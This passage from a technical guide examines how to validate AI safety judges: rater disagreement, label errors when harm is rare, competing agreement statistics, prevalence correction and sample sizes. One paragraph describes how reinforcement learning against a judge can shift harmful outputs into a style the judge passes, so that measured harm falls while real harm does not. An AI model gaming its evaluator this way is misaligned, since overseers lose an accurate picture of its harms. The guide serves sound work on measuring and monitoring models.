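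A judge can have an alpha near 0.8 and still miss serious cases. The four judges the researchers tested failed to recognise between 15% and 23% of the cases that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but also the highest miss rate, while GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) and the lowest miss rate.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, whose staff led the study. They trained together and received feedback throughout the study. This is sensible and probably raised their agreement, but it can also teach raters the same mistakes.

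### A judge far below the experts

Sometimes human disagreement explains very little of a judge's poor result. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on chemical and biological dangers. Three experts scored 50 conversations from 0 to 100 for how well the model resisted pressure to help, and 50 responses on the same scale for how usable the harmful content was. The experts saw neither the models' names nor the judge's scores.

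The experts' intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores, was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harmful content. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reached only 0.51 on each when compared with the experts' average. It ranked the items in a roughly similar order, but its scores averaged 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harmful content.

Jin and colleagues write that a judge can't agree with the experts' consensus more than the experts agree with each other. This isn't always true, as the 79% and 88% in the earlier example show, but the exception makes no difference here because the judge's agreement was so far below the experts'.

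The gap between the judge's score and the experts' average depended on how dangerous the experts considered the item. The table gives the median gap.

| Experts' majority verdict | Resistance (high score = safe) | Harmful content (high score = dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

On resistance, the judge overrated the model most in the conversations that the experts considered unsafe. On harmful content, it exaggerated the danger of safe responses but scored unsafe ones much as the experts did. Both patterns are consistent with a judge that adds the most points where the experts gave few. This is dangerous when a low score means unsafe, because the judge then makes unsafe responses look safer than they are.

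Subtracting 23.8 points from every resistance score would correct the average but would not restore the gap between safe and unsafe conversations. Training depends on that gap, which would be roughly 40 points smaller with this judge as the reward. The groups are small, though, with only 50 items on each scale.

One of the experts gave lower scores than the other two on both scales. Jin and colleagues call this expert stricter, which is accurate for resistance. But a low score for harmful content means the material is less useful to an attacker, so the expert was more lenient on that scale. Before averaging experts' scores, a developer should check whether one of them simply uses the scale differently.

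### A separate ceiling for each slice

A ceiling measured on all responses together can be wrong for every subset that matters. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes physicians' judgements on whether a response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements on 29,511 cases. The physicians were split on 22.5% of the cases.

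Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, so the formula above gives a rough ceiling for each kind of case. The last three rows come from a smaller set of 8,526 cases, in which a separate group of physicians had marked what was uncertain.

| Kind of case | Physicians split | Perfect judge's expected agreement with one physician |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty appropriately | 19.2% | 89% |
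| Referring emergencies | 25.8% | 85% |
| Asking for missing context | 30.0% | 82% |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 93% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 93% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 83% |

A judge that agrees with individual physicians on 84% of emergency referral cases has almost no measurable room for improvement. On cases without uncertainty, the same 84% agreement would leave a nine-point gap that the physicians' errors can't explain.

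(Borgohain and Mariathas also cite agreement of 55–75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a model. That range probably uses a different measure, since a split rate of 22.5% means that pairs of physicians agreed on about 77% of cases.)

The limit set by human disagreement can also depend on which model wrote the responses. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the GPT-4o judge's alpha against the consensus was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. The clinicians were also most consistent on GPT-4o's conversations, and in practice sessions they had agreed less about chatbots that wrote longer, more complex replies. Each chatbot had only 30 conversations, and GPT-4o was judging its own replies, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, developers should measure human agreement again if their model starts writing longer answers during training.

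Hard cases do the most to lower the agreement a judge can reach with human labels. Ferrao and colleagues chose requests that an automatic classifier found difficult, and the chance-corrected agreement between people was only 0.55. Their new labels matched those of the original dataset on 72% of requests. A developer who adds borderline cases to a test set, as the previous section recommends, should therefore expect lower agreement even from a perfect judge.

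### Wrong labels when harm is rare

Label errors distort miss rates most when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and raters label all ten correctly but also mislabel 1% of the harmless responses as harmful. Those errors add about 100, so the set appears to contain about 110 harmful responses. A perfect judge would flag only the real ten, so it would appear to miss about 100 of the 110, or 91%.

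If p is the true base rate and h is the share of harmless responses that raters label harmful, then

apparent miss rate of a perfect judge = (1 − p) × h / (p + (1 − p) × h)

| True base rate | Apparent miss rate of a perfect judge when h = 1% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, such labels can barely distinguish a good judge from a bad one. A judge that misses four of the ten harmful responses would appear to miss 104 out of 110, or 95%. A judge that made the same mistakes as the raters would appear to miss none. Overall agreement does not reveal this problem, since the perfect judge still agrees with the labels 99% of the time.

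Raters who overlook harm distort the result in the other direction. Suppose they label two of the ten harmful responses acceptable, and the judge passes those two and two others. Its true miss rate is 40%, but measured against the labels it is only 25% (two misses out of eight), leaving aside the mislabelled harmless responses.

Weighted samples multiply these mistakes. In the earlier example of 100,000 responses, people labelled 500 of the judge's confident passes and found one harmful response, which stood for 190 in the pool. If they had also mislabelled 1% of the harmless ones, they would have reported about five more, adding 950 harmless responses to the estimated number of harmful ones. The estimated miss rate would have risen from 28% to 51%, even if every other label was correct.

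### Checking the labels again

A developer can remove many of these false labels with few extra labels by having more people label every response that the first rater calls harmful. In the set of 10,000, two more raters for each of the 110 apparently harmful responses would take 220 labels. If the new raters also mislabel 1% of harmless responses, independently of the first rater, and the majority decides, only about two of the 100 false labels would remain. The perfect judge's apparent miss rate would then fall from 91% to 17%. Real raters won't be fully independent, because a response that misled one person will probably mislead others. This check also doesn't correct the labels of harmful responses that the first rater called acceptable.

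Another common method is to recheck only the cases where the judge and the human label disagree. The reviewers for the AI Security Leaderboard overturned 18 of the 84 human labels they rechecked this way, so the method does find mistakes, but it favours the judge.

Suppose the raters are wrong on 100 of 1,000 responses, and the judge is also wrong on 100, including 50 that the raters got wrong. The labels and the judge then disagree on 100 responses, so agreement is 90%. A careful panel reviews those 100 and sides with the judge on 50 of them. Agreement rises to 95%, although the judge is right only 90% of the time. The review could not have lowered agreement, because the panel checked only the disagreements and never saw the 50 mistakes that the raters and the judge shared.

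To correct this, the panel should also review a random sample of the agreements. If it reviews 90 of the 900, it will find about five shared mistakes. Each represents ten among the 900, which brings the estimated number of judge errors back to 100. The panel should see neither the original label nor the judge's verdict. When harm is rare, nearly all the agreements are passes, so the developer needs the same targeted sampling used to find misses.

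Majority voting quickly reduces errors that raters make independently. If each rater is wrong 12% of the time, a panel of three is wrong 4% of the time and a panel of five 1.4%. The choice of raters may matter as much as the number. Bentley and colleagues' panels each had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, and 113 ratings ended in a two-to-one split. The psychologist was outvoted in 7 of these, compared with about 38 expected if all three raters had been equally likely to be outvoted. The psychologists may have applied the rules more reliably, or their views may have been the most typical.

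Replacing unusual raters helps little when the cases themselves are hard to label. In the HealthBench data, consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

Giving raters better information is more promising. Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no visible effect. Raters should therefore see the whole conversation, and the content rules should say how to label a response when a key fact, such as the user's age, is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but none rated the same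 case twice, so this can't be measured from the data. A developer can measure it by having raters label some of their earlier cases again.

### Responses with more than one defensible label

Second labels and panels help only if each response has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that many responses don't. When a rule is vague or the context is incomplete, one rater may find both "harmful" and "acceptable" reasonable, but the form allows only one answer. They call this rating indeterminacy.

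Consider two responses, and assume that raters who accept both labels choose each one half the time.

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Raters who choose "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Response B | 0% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Both responses received identical vote counts, with a majority for "acceptable". But 60% of raters think "harmful" is a reasonable label for B, compared with 30% for A. A developer who wants to flag every response that most raters think could reasonably be labeled harmful should flag B and pass A, but the raters' single answers don't show this difference.

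When a rater must pick one label but finds several reasonable, the label doesn't show which others the rater would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis can recover this information unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit. A simple solution is to add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In their simulations, one label per response with clear instructions of this kind was as useful for choosing a judge as three labels per response without them.

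Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. If people label uncertain cases "acceptable" and the judge labels them "harmful", they will disagree on B even though both identify the same two readings.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected the usual way, by agreement with forced-choice labels, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with labels that allow several answers. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best judge by the multiple-answer labels and the second worst by the forced-choice labels.

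However, the toxicity result depends on how often the researchers assumed that raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would still have considered it reasonable, since the original raters gave only one answer each. In one version of the analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges when the assumed rate was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best at 30% and 40%. Finding out which assumption is right would require labels that let people mark several answers.

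In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco take nearly the opposite view, treating disagreement as a sign that the rules are incomplete. They use a long document for each category of harm (the one on harassment is over 300 lines) to settle as many borderline cases as possible. They argue that people can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition, while a language model can read the whole document for every case.

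To test this, they gave the same documents to people and to three leading models, which labelled the user's intent in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The table shows how often three raters did not all agree.

| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

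The difference on non-violent crime is large. On harassment it amounts to only two or three conversations.

The researchers then examined the 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed, and found two mistakes that people made repeatedly. They put a conversation in one category and ignored others that also applied. They also reacted to alarming wording, for instance by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target, even though the rules excluded such threats. A majority vote doesn't remove errors like these, because labelers share them.

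This is good evidence that models can follow long rules more consistently than people do. It is weaker evidence that the models' labels are correct, because the researchers reviewed only the cases where people and models disagreed, and so missed any mistakes that both made. Models from different companies can also share errors, as the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did.

Berlin and Swanda also report that, in the best case, detailed rules cut disagreement between models on ordinary chatbot conversations from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, a factor of 57. But harm is rare in such conversations, and the detailed rules exclude many cases that a short definition covers. Two models that flag fewer conversations will disagree less often even if they are no better at recognising harm.

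Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the disagreements that remained between leading models and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same rules, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Detailed rules can settle many borderline cases, and a "Maybe" option can record the ones they leave open.

The developer then has to choose how unclear cases count. Suppose raters mark 100 responses as clearly harmful and 40 as unclear, and the judge flags 90 of the clearly harmful responses and 16 of the unclear ones. Its miss rate is 10% on the clear cases alone and 24% if the unclear ones count as harmful. The developer should decide before labelling starts which rate will determine whether the judge passes, and should report both.

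## Which statistic to report

Once a developer has a labelled sample, they have to turn the counts of misses, false alarms and correct verdicts into figures that others can compare. Papers on judges use at least eight statistics to do this, and two of them can rank the same pair of judges in opposite orders.

### What each statistic measures

In the formulas below, A is overall agreement, p is the base rate, q is the share of responses that the judge flags, r is the average of p and q, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Four of the statistics adjust A for agreement that could arise by chance. They all have the form

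(A − e) / (1 − e)

where e is the agreement expected by chance, and they differ mainly in how they calculate e. A value of 1 is perfect agreement. A value of 0 means that agreement is no better than chance, as that statistic defines it.

| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | A | How often do the judge and the human label match? |
| Cohen's kappa | e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | How far does agreement exceed that of two raters who flag these shares of responses at random? |
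| Krippendorff's alpha | e = r² + (1 − r)² | The same, if both raters flagged the average share |
| Gwet's AC1 | e = 2r(1 − r) | How much agreement is left after an allowance for responses on which a rater guessed? |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | e = 1/2, which gives 2A − 1 | How far does agreement exceed that of a coin toss? |
| F1 | 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms) | How closely do the flagged responses match the harmful ones? |
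| Balanced accuracy | 1 − (m + f) / 2 | How often is the judge right, if harmful and acceptable responses count equally as groups? |
| Youden's J | 1 − m − f | How much more often does the judge flag a harmful response than an acceptable one? |

Alpha also corrects for small samples, but the correction hardly matters beyond about ten responses. Its main advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits panels.

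The choice of statistic matters little when the two labels are about equally common. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, gives an example in which two raters agree on 75 of 100 cases and use both labels often. All four chance-corrected statistics are 0.50 or 0.51.

The statistics diverge when harm is rare. The table below applies them to the judge that misses 40% of harmful responses and flags 1% of acceptable ones, and to a program that passes every response.

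| | Judge, 1% of responses harmful | Pass everything, 1% harmful | Same judge, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 98.6% | 99.0% | 79.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | −0.005 | 0.57 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.61 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.59 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.795 | 0.5 | 0.795 |
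| Youden's J | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

In the first kappa calculation, the judge flags 1.59% of the responses and people call 1% harmful. Two raters flagging those shares at random would agree on 0.0159 × 0.01 + 0.9841 × 0.99 = 97.44% of responses, so kappa is (0.9861 − 0.9744) / (1 − 0.9744) = 0.46. For AC1, the chance agreement e is only 2 × 0.01295 × 0.98705 = 0.0256, so AC1 is almost the same as the overall agreement.

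AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa give the useless program a higher score than the judge, as overall agreement does. Only balanced accuracy and J stay the same when the base rate changes.

### Why kappa moves when the judge doesn't

Kappa can be rewritten in terms of J:

kappa = 2p(1 − p) × J / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

With this judge's two error rates held fixed, kappa is 0.10 when 0.1% of the responses are harmful, 0.46 at 1%, 0.68 at 10%, 0.59 at 50% and 0.23 at 90%. A developer who adds harmful responses to a test set to measure misses will therefore usually also raise kappa, so the result can't meaningfully be compared with a kappa from ordinary traffic.

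In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out studies for a literature review and compared its choices with a person's. Kappa was 0.875 on a test set of 56 studies, 17 of them relevant, but 0.045 on the full set of 8,277, where only 34 were relevant.

The model did somewhat worse on the full set than on the test set. It wrongly included 14% of the irrelevant studies, up from 5%, and J fell from 0.89 to 0.78. But with the full set's error rates and the test set's mix of studies, kappa would still have been about 0.73, so most of kappa's drop to 0.045 comes from the change in base rate.

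AC1 fell only from 0.906 to 0.843, but that description may be less fair than it looks, because a program that rejected all 8,277 studies would have an AC1 of 0.996.

### The dispute over AC1

Gwet argues that kappa's chance term makes sense only if the two raters decide independently on every item. Raters who agree most of the time clearly aren't doing that, so he thinks kappa subtracts agreement that wasn't due to chance. AC1 instead assumes that raters guess by tossing a fair coin on some items and are certain about the rest. It estimates the share of guesses from how evenly the two labels are split, so a lopsided split implies little guessing.

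AC1 became more popular after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two on diagnoses of personality disorders. It is now also used in research on language-model judges. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses AC1 as its main statistic because its labels are heavily skewed, and reports a version of kappa only for completeness. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which examines judges of search results, does the same because kappa falls towards zero in groups where nearly every document has the same label.

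Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that switching from kappa to AC1 changes the quantity being measured. AC1's chance term, 2r(1 − r), is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree* if both flagged a share r of the items. As one label becomes rarer, chance agreement rises and chance disagreement falls, so if overall agreement stays at, say, 90%, kappa goes down and AC1 goes up.

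This makes AC1 behave oddly. If two raters each independently flag a random 1% of responses, they agree 98% of the time and their AC1 is 0.98. In a more extreme example from Vach and Gerke, two raters each label 90% of the items positive and disagree on 20%, the most possible with those shares. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

They also warn against applying kappa's verbal scale, which runs from "slight" to "almost perfect", to AC1. The example judge would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, even though it misses 40% of the harmful cases.

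Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has some separate use. Menzner and Leidner (2026) take a similar position in *Multi-Label Agreement*. They say that the coefficients measure different things, and that researchers should choose the main one before seeing the results and report the base rate alongside it. They also cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from one small sample to the next. That stability is an advantage for comparing raters with each other. But it is a poor reason to use AC1 to check a judge on rare harm, because it comes partly from AC1 hardly responding to the harmful cases. In the 10,000 responses, a judge that misses every harmful case and raises no false alarms scores 0.990, while a perfect judge scores 1.

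### The case for balanced accuracy

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, use judges to compare how often models break a rule. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference it measures between them is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.59, a true gap of ten percentage points appears as 5.9. They recommend choosing the judge with the highest J and reporting it as balanced accuracy, (J + 1) / 2, which looks more familiar.

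They reject F1 because it ignores acceptable responses that the judge correctly passes, and because its value changes if "acceptable" becomes the positive class. They reject kappa and alpha because these measure consistency between two raters, whereas a developer wants to know whether the judge is right.

One case in the paper compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are harmful. The kappa, AC1 and F1 figures below follow from the paper's counts.

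| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses missed | 20 of 83 | 36 of 83 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Overall agreement | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Everything except balanced accuracy and J favours judge B, which misses nearly twice as many harmful responses.

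Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Each judge had random error rates and ranked five models by how often they broke a rule. In 75.2% of the choices, selecting by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for overall agreement and 61.7% for F1. When selecting by balanced accuracy missed the best judge, the loss in ranking accuracy was about half as large as with overall agreement.

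The direction of this result is believable, but the size depends on the set-up. The simulation drew both error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so half of its judges were worse than guessing, which few developers would consider using. (The paper is also inconsistent about the sample sizes. The main text gives 800 labelled responses for checking each judge, and the appendix gives 2,000 for the same results.)

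For J not to depend on the base rate, the labels must also be correct. If raters wrongly call 1% of acceptable responses harmful, a perfect judge's measured J is 0.96 when the base rate is 20% but only 0.09 when it is 0.1%.

### Balanced accuracy for a judge reward

The case for reporting J is stronger here than in comparing models, because J equals the gap in average reward between acceptable and harmful responses. If the reward is the judge's probability instead of a pass or a flag, subtracting the average reward of the harmful responses from that of the acceptable ones gives this gap directly.

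But balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, even though they have different effects in training. Suppose one judge misses 40% of harmful responses and flags 1% of acceptable ones, and another misses 1% and flags 40%. Both have a J of 0.59. Now suppose the trained model writes eight harmful responses to a prompt. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one earns the reward is 98% with the first judge and 8% with the second. The second judge is much more likely to produce a model that refuses too often, which is also a serious fault.

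A fall in J can hide an improvement in the miss rate. When the trained model had access to stored memories, the judge raised more false alarms, which lowered its J from 0.91 to 0.82, even though it missed a smaller share of the harmful responses.

An overall J can also be high even when the judge does badly on one slice. Averaging the per-slice J values has the same problem, since nine slices at 0.90 and one at −0.10 average 0.80. The results should list the slice with the lowest J on its own line.

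Collot and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that safety teams may care most about catching violations, and they advise looking at both error rates as well as the single score.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A developer who wants a single number can state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss costs as much as C false alarms, the average cost per response is

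C × p × m + (1 − p) × f

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends this measure, called expected cost, over F1 and related metrics. To make it easier to interpret, Ferrer divides it by the cost of passing everything or flagging everything, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

On the 10,000 responses, the judge makes 40 misses and 99 false alarms, while passing every response would produce 100 misses. If both errors count equally, the ratio of the judge's errors to those from passing everything is 139 / 100 = 1.39, and the judge looks worse than no judge. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the ratio is 459 / 900 = 0.51.

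Ferrer's formula also shows that balanced accuracy, by weighting the two error rates equally, counts one miss as much as (1 − p) / p false alarms, where p is the share of responses that are harmful. That is one false alarm when p is 50%, 11 at 8.3%, and 99 at 1%. The ratio therefore changes with the mix of responses in the labelled sample, even though the harm done by a miss stays the same. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) rejects balanced accuracy because no fixed set of values for right and wrong verdicts produces it at every base rate, so it will rank some judges wrongly.

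In Collot and colleagues' comparison, judge A catches 16 more harmful responses than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Most safety teams would probably accept that trade-off for dangerous material. If only 1% of the responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than about 36 times as bad for judge A to be the better choice.

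As Ferrer points out, the base rate in the cost formula should match the judge's intended use. It doesn't have to come from the labelled sample. When the judge is used as a reward, the base rate is the share of harmful responses among those written by the model being trained. A developer can measure m and f on a sample with many harmful cases and then put the model's share of harmful responses into the formula.

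Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, put the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. Their weighted accuracy is

(C × caught + correctly passed) / (C × harmful + acceptable)

One paper compares two classifiers on 100 cases, 20 of them positive, and treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The first classifier calls every case negative. The second catches 15 of the 20 positives but wrongly flags 30 of the 80 negatives. Ordinary accuracy is 80% for the first and 65% for the second. Weighting each positive case nine times as heavily as a negative one changes those figures to about 31% and 71%.

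C is hard to choose because nobody knows how many needless refusals are as bad as one set of instructions for a nerve agent, and the number would be far lower for shoplifting advice. C should therefore differ between slices, and the developer should check whether other plausible values change the ranking of the judges. Weighting each error separately also treats ten scattered misses the same as ten misses of one kind, although training is more likely to pick up a repeated pattern.

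### Both error rates, with counts, for each slice

Reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for each slice avoids most of these problems. With these two rates and a base rate, a reader can apply a different value of C and calculate every statistic in the first table, except for alpha's small correction. A reader can't recover the two rates from a single statistic such as J, because a J of 0.59 fits any two error rates that add up to 41%.

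The counts matter as much as the rates, since a miss rate of 10% could come from one miss in 10 harmful responses or 100 in 1,000. A line in the results might read: "Self-harm, English: missed 6 of 60 harmful responses (10%), flagged 12 of 240 acceptable ones (5%), J = 0.85." If the sample used weights, the line should give the weighted rates and the unweighted counts.

These figures should describe the verdict that sets the reward, which can differ from the judge's notes. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 125 of 220 test conversations, the judge's notes described a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the scoring form had only three headings, for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The automatic check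 that could block a release ignored the scores and failed none of the 220 conversations. Someone who evaluated the notes would have credited the system with catching problems that it let through.

### Correcting a measured harm rate

Developers also use judges to estimate how often a model's responses are harmful, for example before and after training. The share of responses that the judge flags is a biased estimate of this, because it leaves out the misses and includes the false alarms:

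flagged share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

False alarms and misses cancel when the harm rate p equals f / (m + f), which is 2.4% for the example judge. The estimate is too high below that rate, where false alarms outnumber misses, and too low above it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the false-alarm rate matters at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

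Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

estimated harm rate = (flagged share − f) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) develops this correction for language-model judges. Suppose a developer measures the example judge's error rates on the 10,000 labelled responses, then runs it on 10,000 unlabelled ones, and it flags 690. The raw estimate of the share that is harmful is 6.9%, and the corrected estimate is (0.069 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 10%. If 1,000 of the new responses were harmful, the judge would correctly flag 600 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, for a total of 690.

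The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one appears to be, because m and f are estimates as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the variance adds the three sources of error:

[s(1 − s) / n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) / n₀ + p² × m(1 − m) / n₁] / J²

Here s is the flagged share, n is the number of new responses, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of acceptable and harmful responses in the labelled set. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%, and roughly three quarters of the variance comes from having only 100 labelled harmful responses. Running the judge on a million more responses would hardly narrow the interval. Dividing by J² also makes the interval very wide when the judge is weak.

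The correction can make a large difference when the measured rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a miss rate of 12.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2% to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. With those error rates, the correction lowers a measured rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a measured rate of 20% at 20%. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

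Labelling a random sample of the new responses is sometimes a better use of the same people's time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. By their formula, even with a judge that misses 5% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the corrected estimate beats human labels alone only if the harm rate is between about 6% and 94%. For rarer harm, the correction is most useful when a developer has an older labelled set and can't label the new responses.

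### When the correction fails

Unlike some other methods, the correction still works if the base rate differs between the labelled set and the new responses. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, adds the average difference in the labelled set (labels minus verdicts) to the share of new responses the judge flags. In the example, people labelled 1% of the labelled set harmful and the judge flagged 1.59%, so this method would lower the new figure from 6.9% to 6.3%, although the true rate is 10%.

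The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate to be the same on the new responses as on the human-labelled ones. Reinforcement learning against the judge can break this condition. Suppose training leaves the harm rate at 10% but shifts the harmful responses towards a style that the judge usually passes, so that its miss rate doubles to 80%. The judge now flags 2.9% of the responses, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated harm rate of 3.2%. The developer would report that training had removed two thirds of the harm.

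To guard against this, people need to label responses from the trained model and measure the judge's error rates again. If the rates differ between groups, such as short and long responses, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and then combining the results. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation labels from the same weighted sample as the daily estimate, so the measured error rates reflect the content people see.

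The correction is impossible when J is 0, because the formula divides by J. Zhang and colleagues' release check had this problem. In one batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. A check that never flags anything gives the same result whether 1% or 90% of the conversations are faulty. If Zhang and colleagues' check had caught a fifth of the faulty conversations and raised no false alarms, flagging 10% of conversations would have implied that half were faulty.

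## How many labelled harmful cases are needed

A judge that catches all 20 harmful responses in a labelled sample has a measured miss rate of zero. But a judge that misses one harmful response in ten would also catch all 20 about 12% of the time. The developer therefore needs to know how high the true miss rate could be, given the sample.

Let p be the true miss rate and n the number of harmful responses in the sample. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the number of harmful cases a developer needs to rule out a miss rate of p or more:

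n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So n is about 3 / p, and the upper bound after n cases without a miss is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no deaths or complications.

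The formula counts only harmful cases, because acceptable responses don't show how often the judge misses harmful ones. The table also gives the number of randomly sampled responses that would need to be labelled to find enough harmful cases on average.

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases, none missed | Random labels, 10% harmful | Random labels, 1% harmful | Random labels, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
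| 10% | 29 | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 299,500 | 2,995,000 |

Which row to aim for depends on how many harmful responses the judge will score in training. Each run with Jev produced 76,800 responses. If 1% of them were harmful, a judge would reward about 38 harmful responses at a 5% miss rate, about eight at 1%, and probably one or none at 0.1%.

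Published checks of judges are usually much smaller than this. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that won't help people get around unjust rules, two reviewers checked the judge on 200 cases and agreed with it whenever it found no harm. Even if it had found no harm in all 200, up to 1.5% of such verdicts could still be wrong. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon a position under argument, validated its judge on 152 items. Even if the model had given in on every item and the judge had caught every case, the judge's miss rate could still be as high as 2%.

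### When the judge misses a few

The exact method for any number of misses comes from Clopper and Pearson. With x misses among n harmful cases, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of x or fewer misses is 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With x = 0, the equation reduces to the one above.

| Misses | Upper bound, 59 harmful cases | 100 cases | 299 cases | 2,995 cases |
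|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% | 0.35% |

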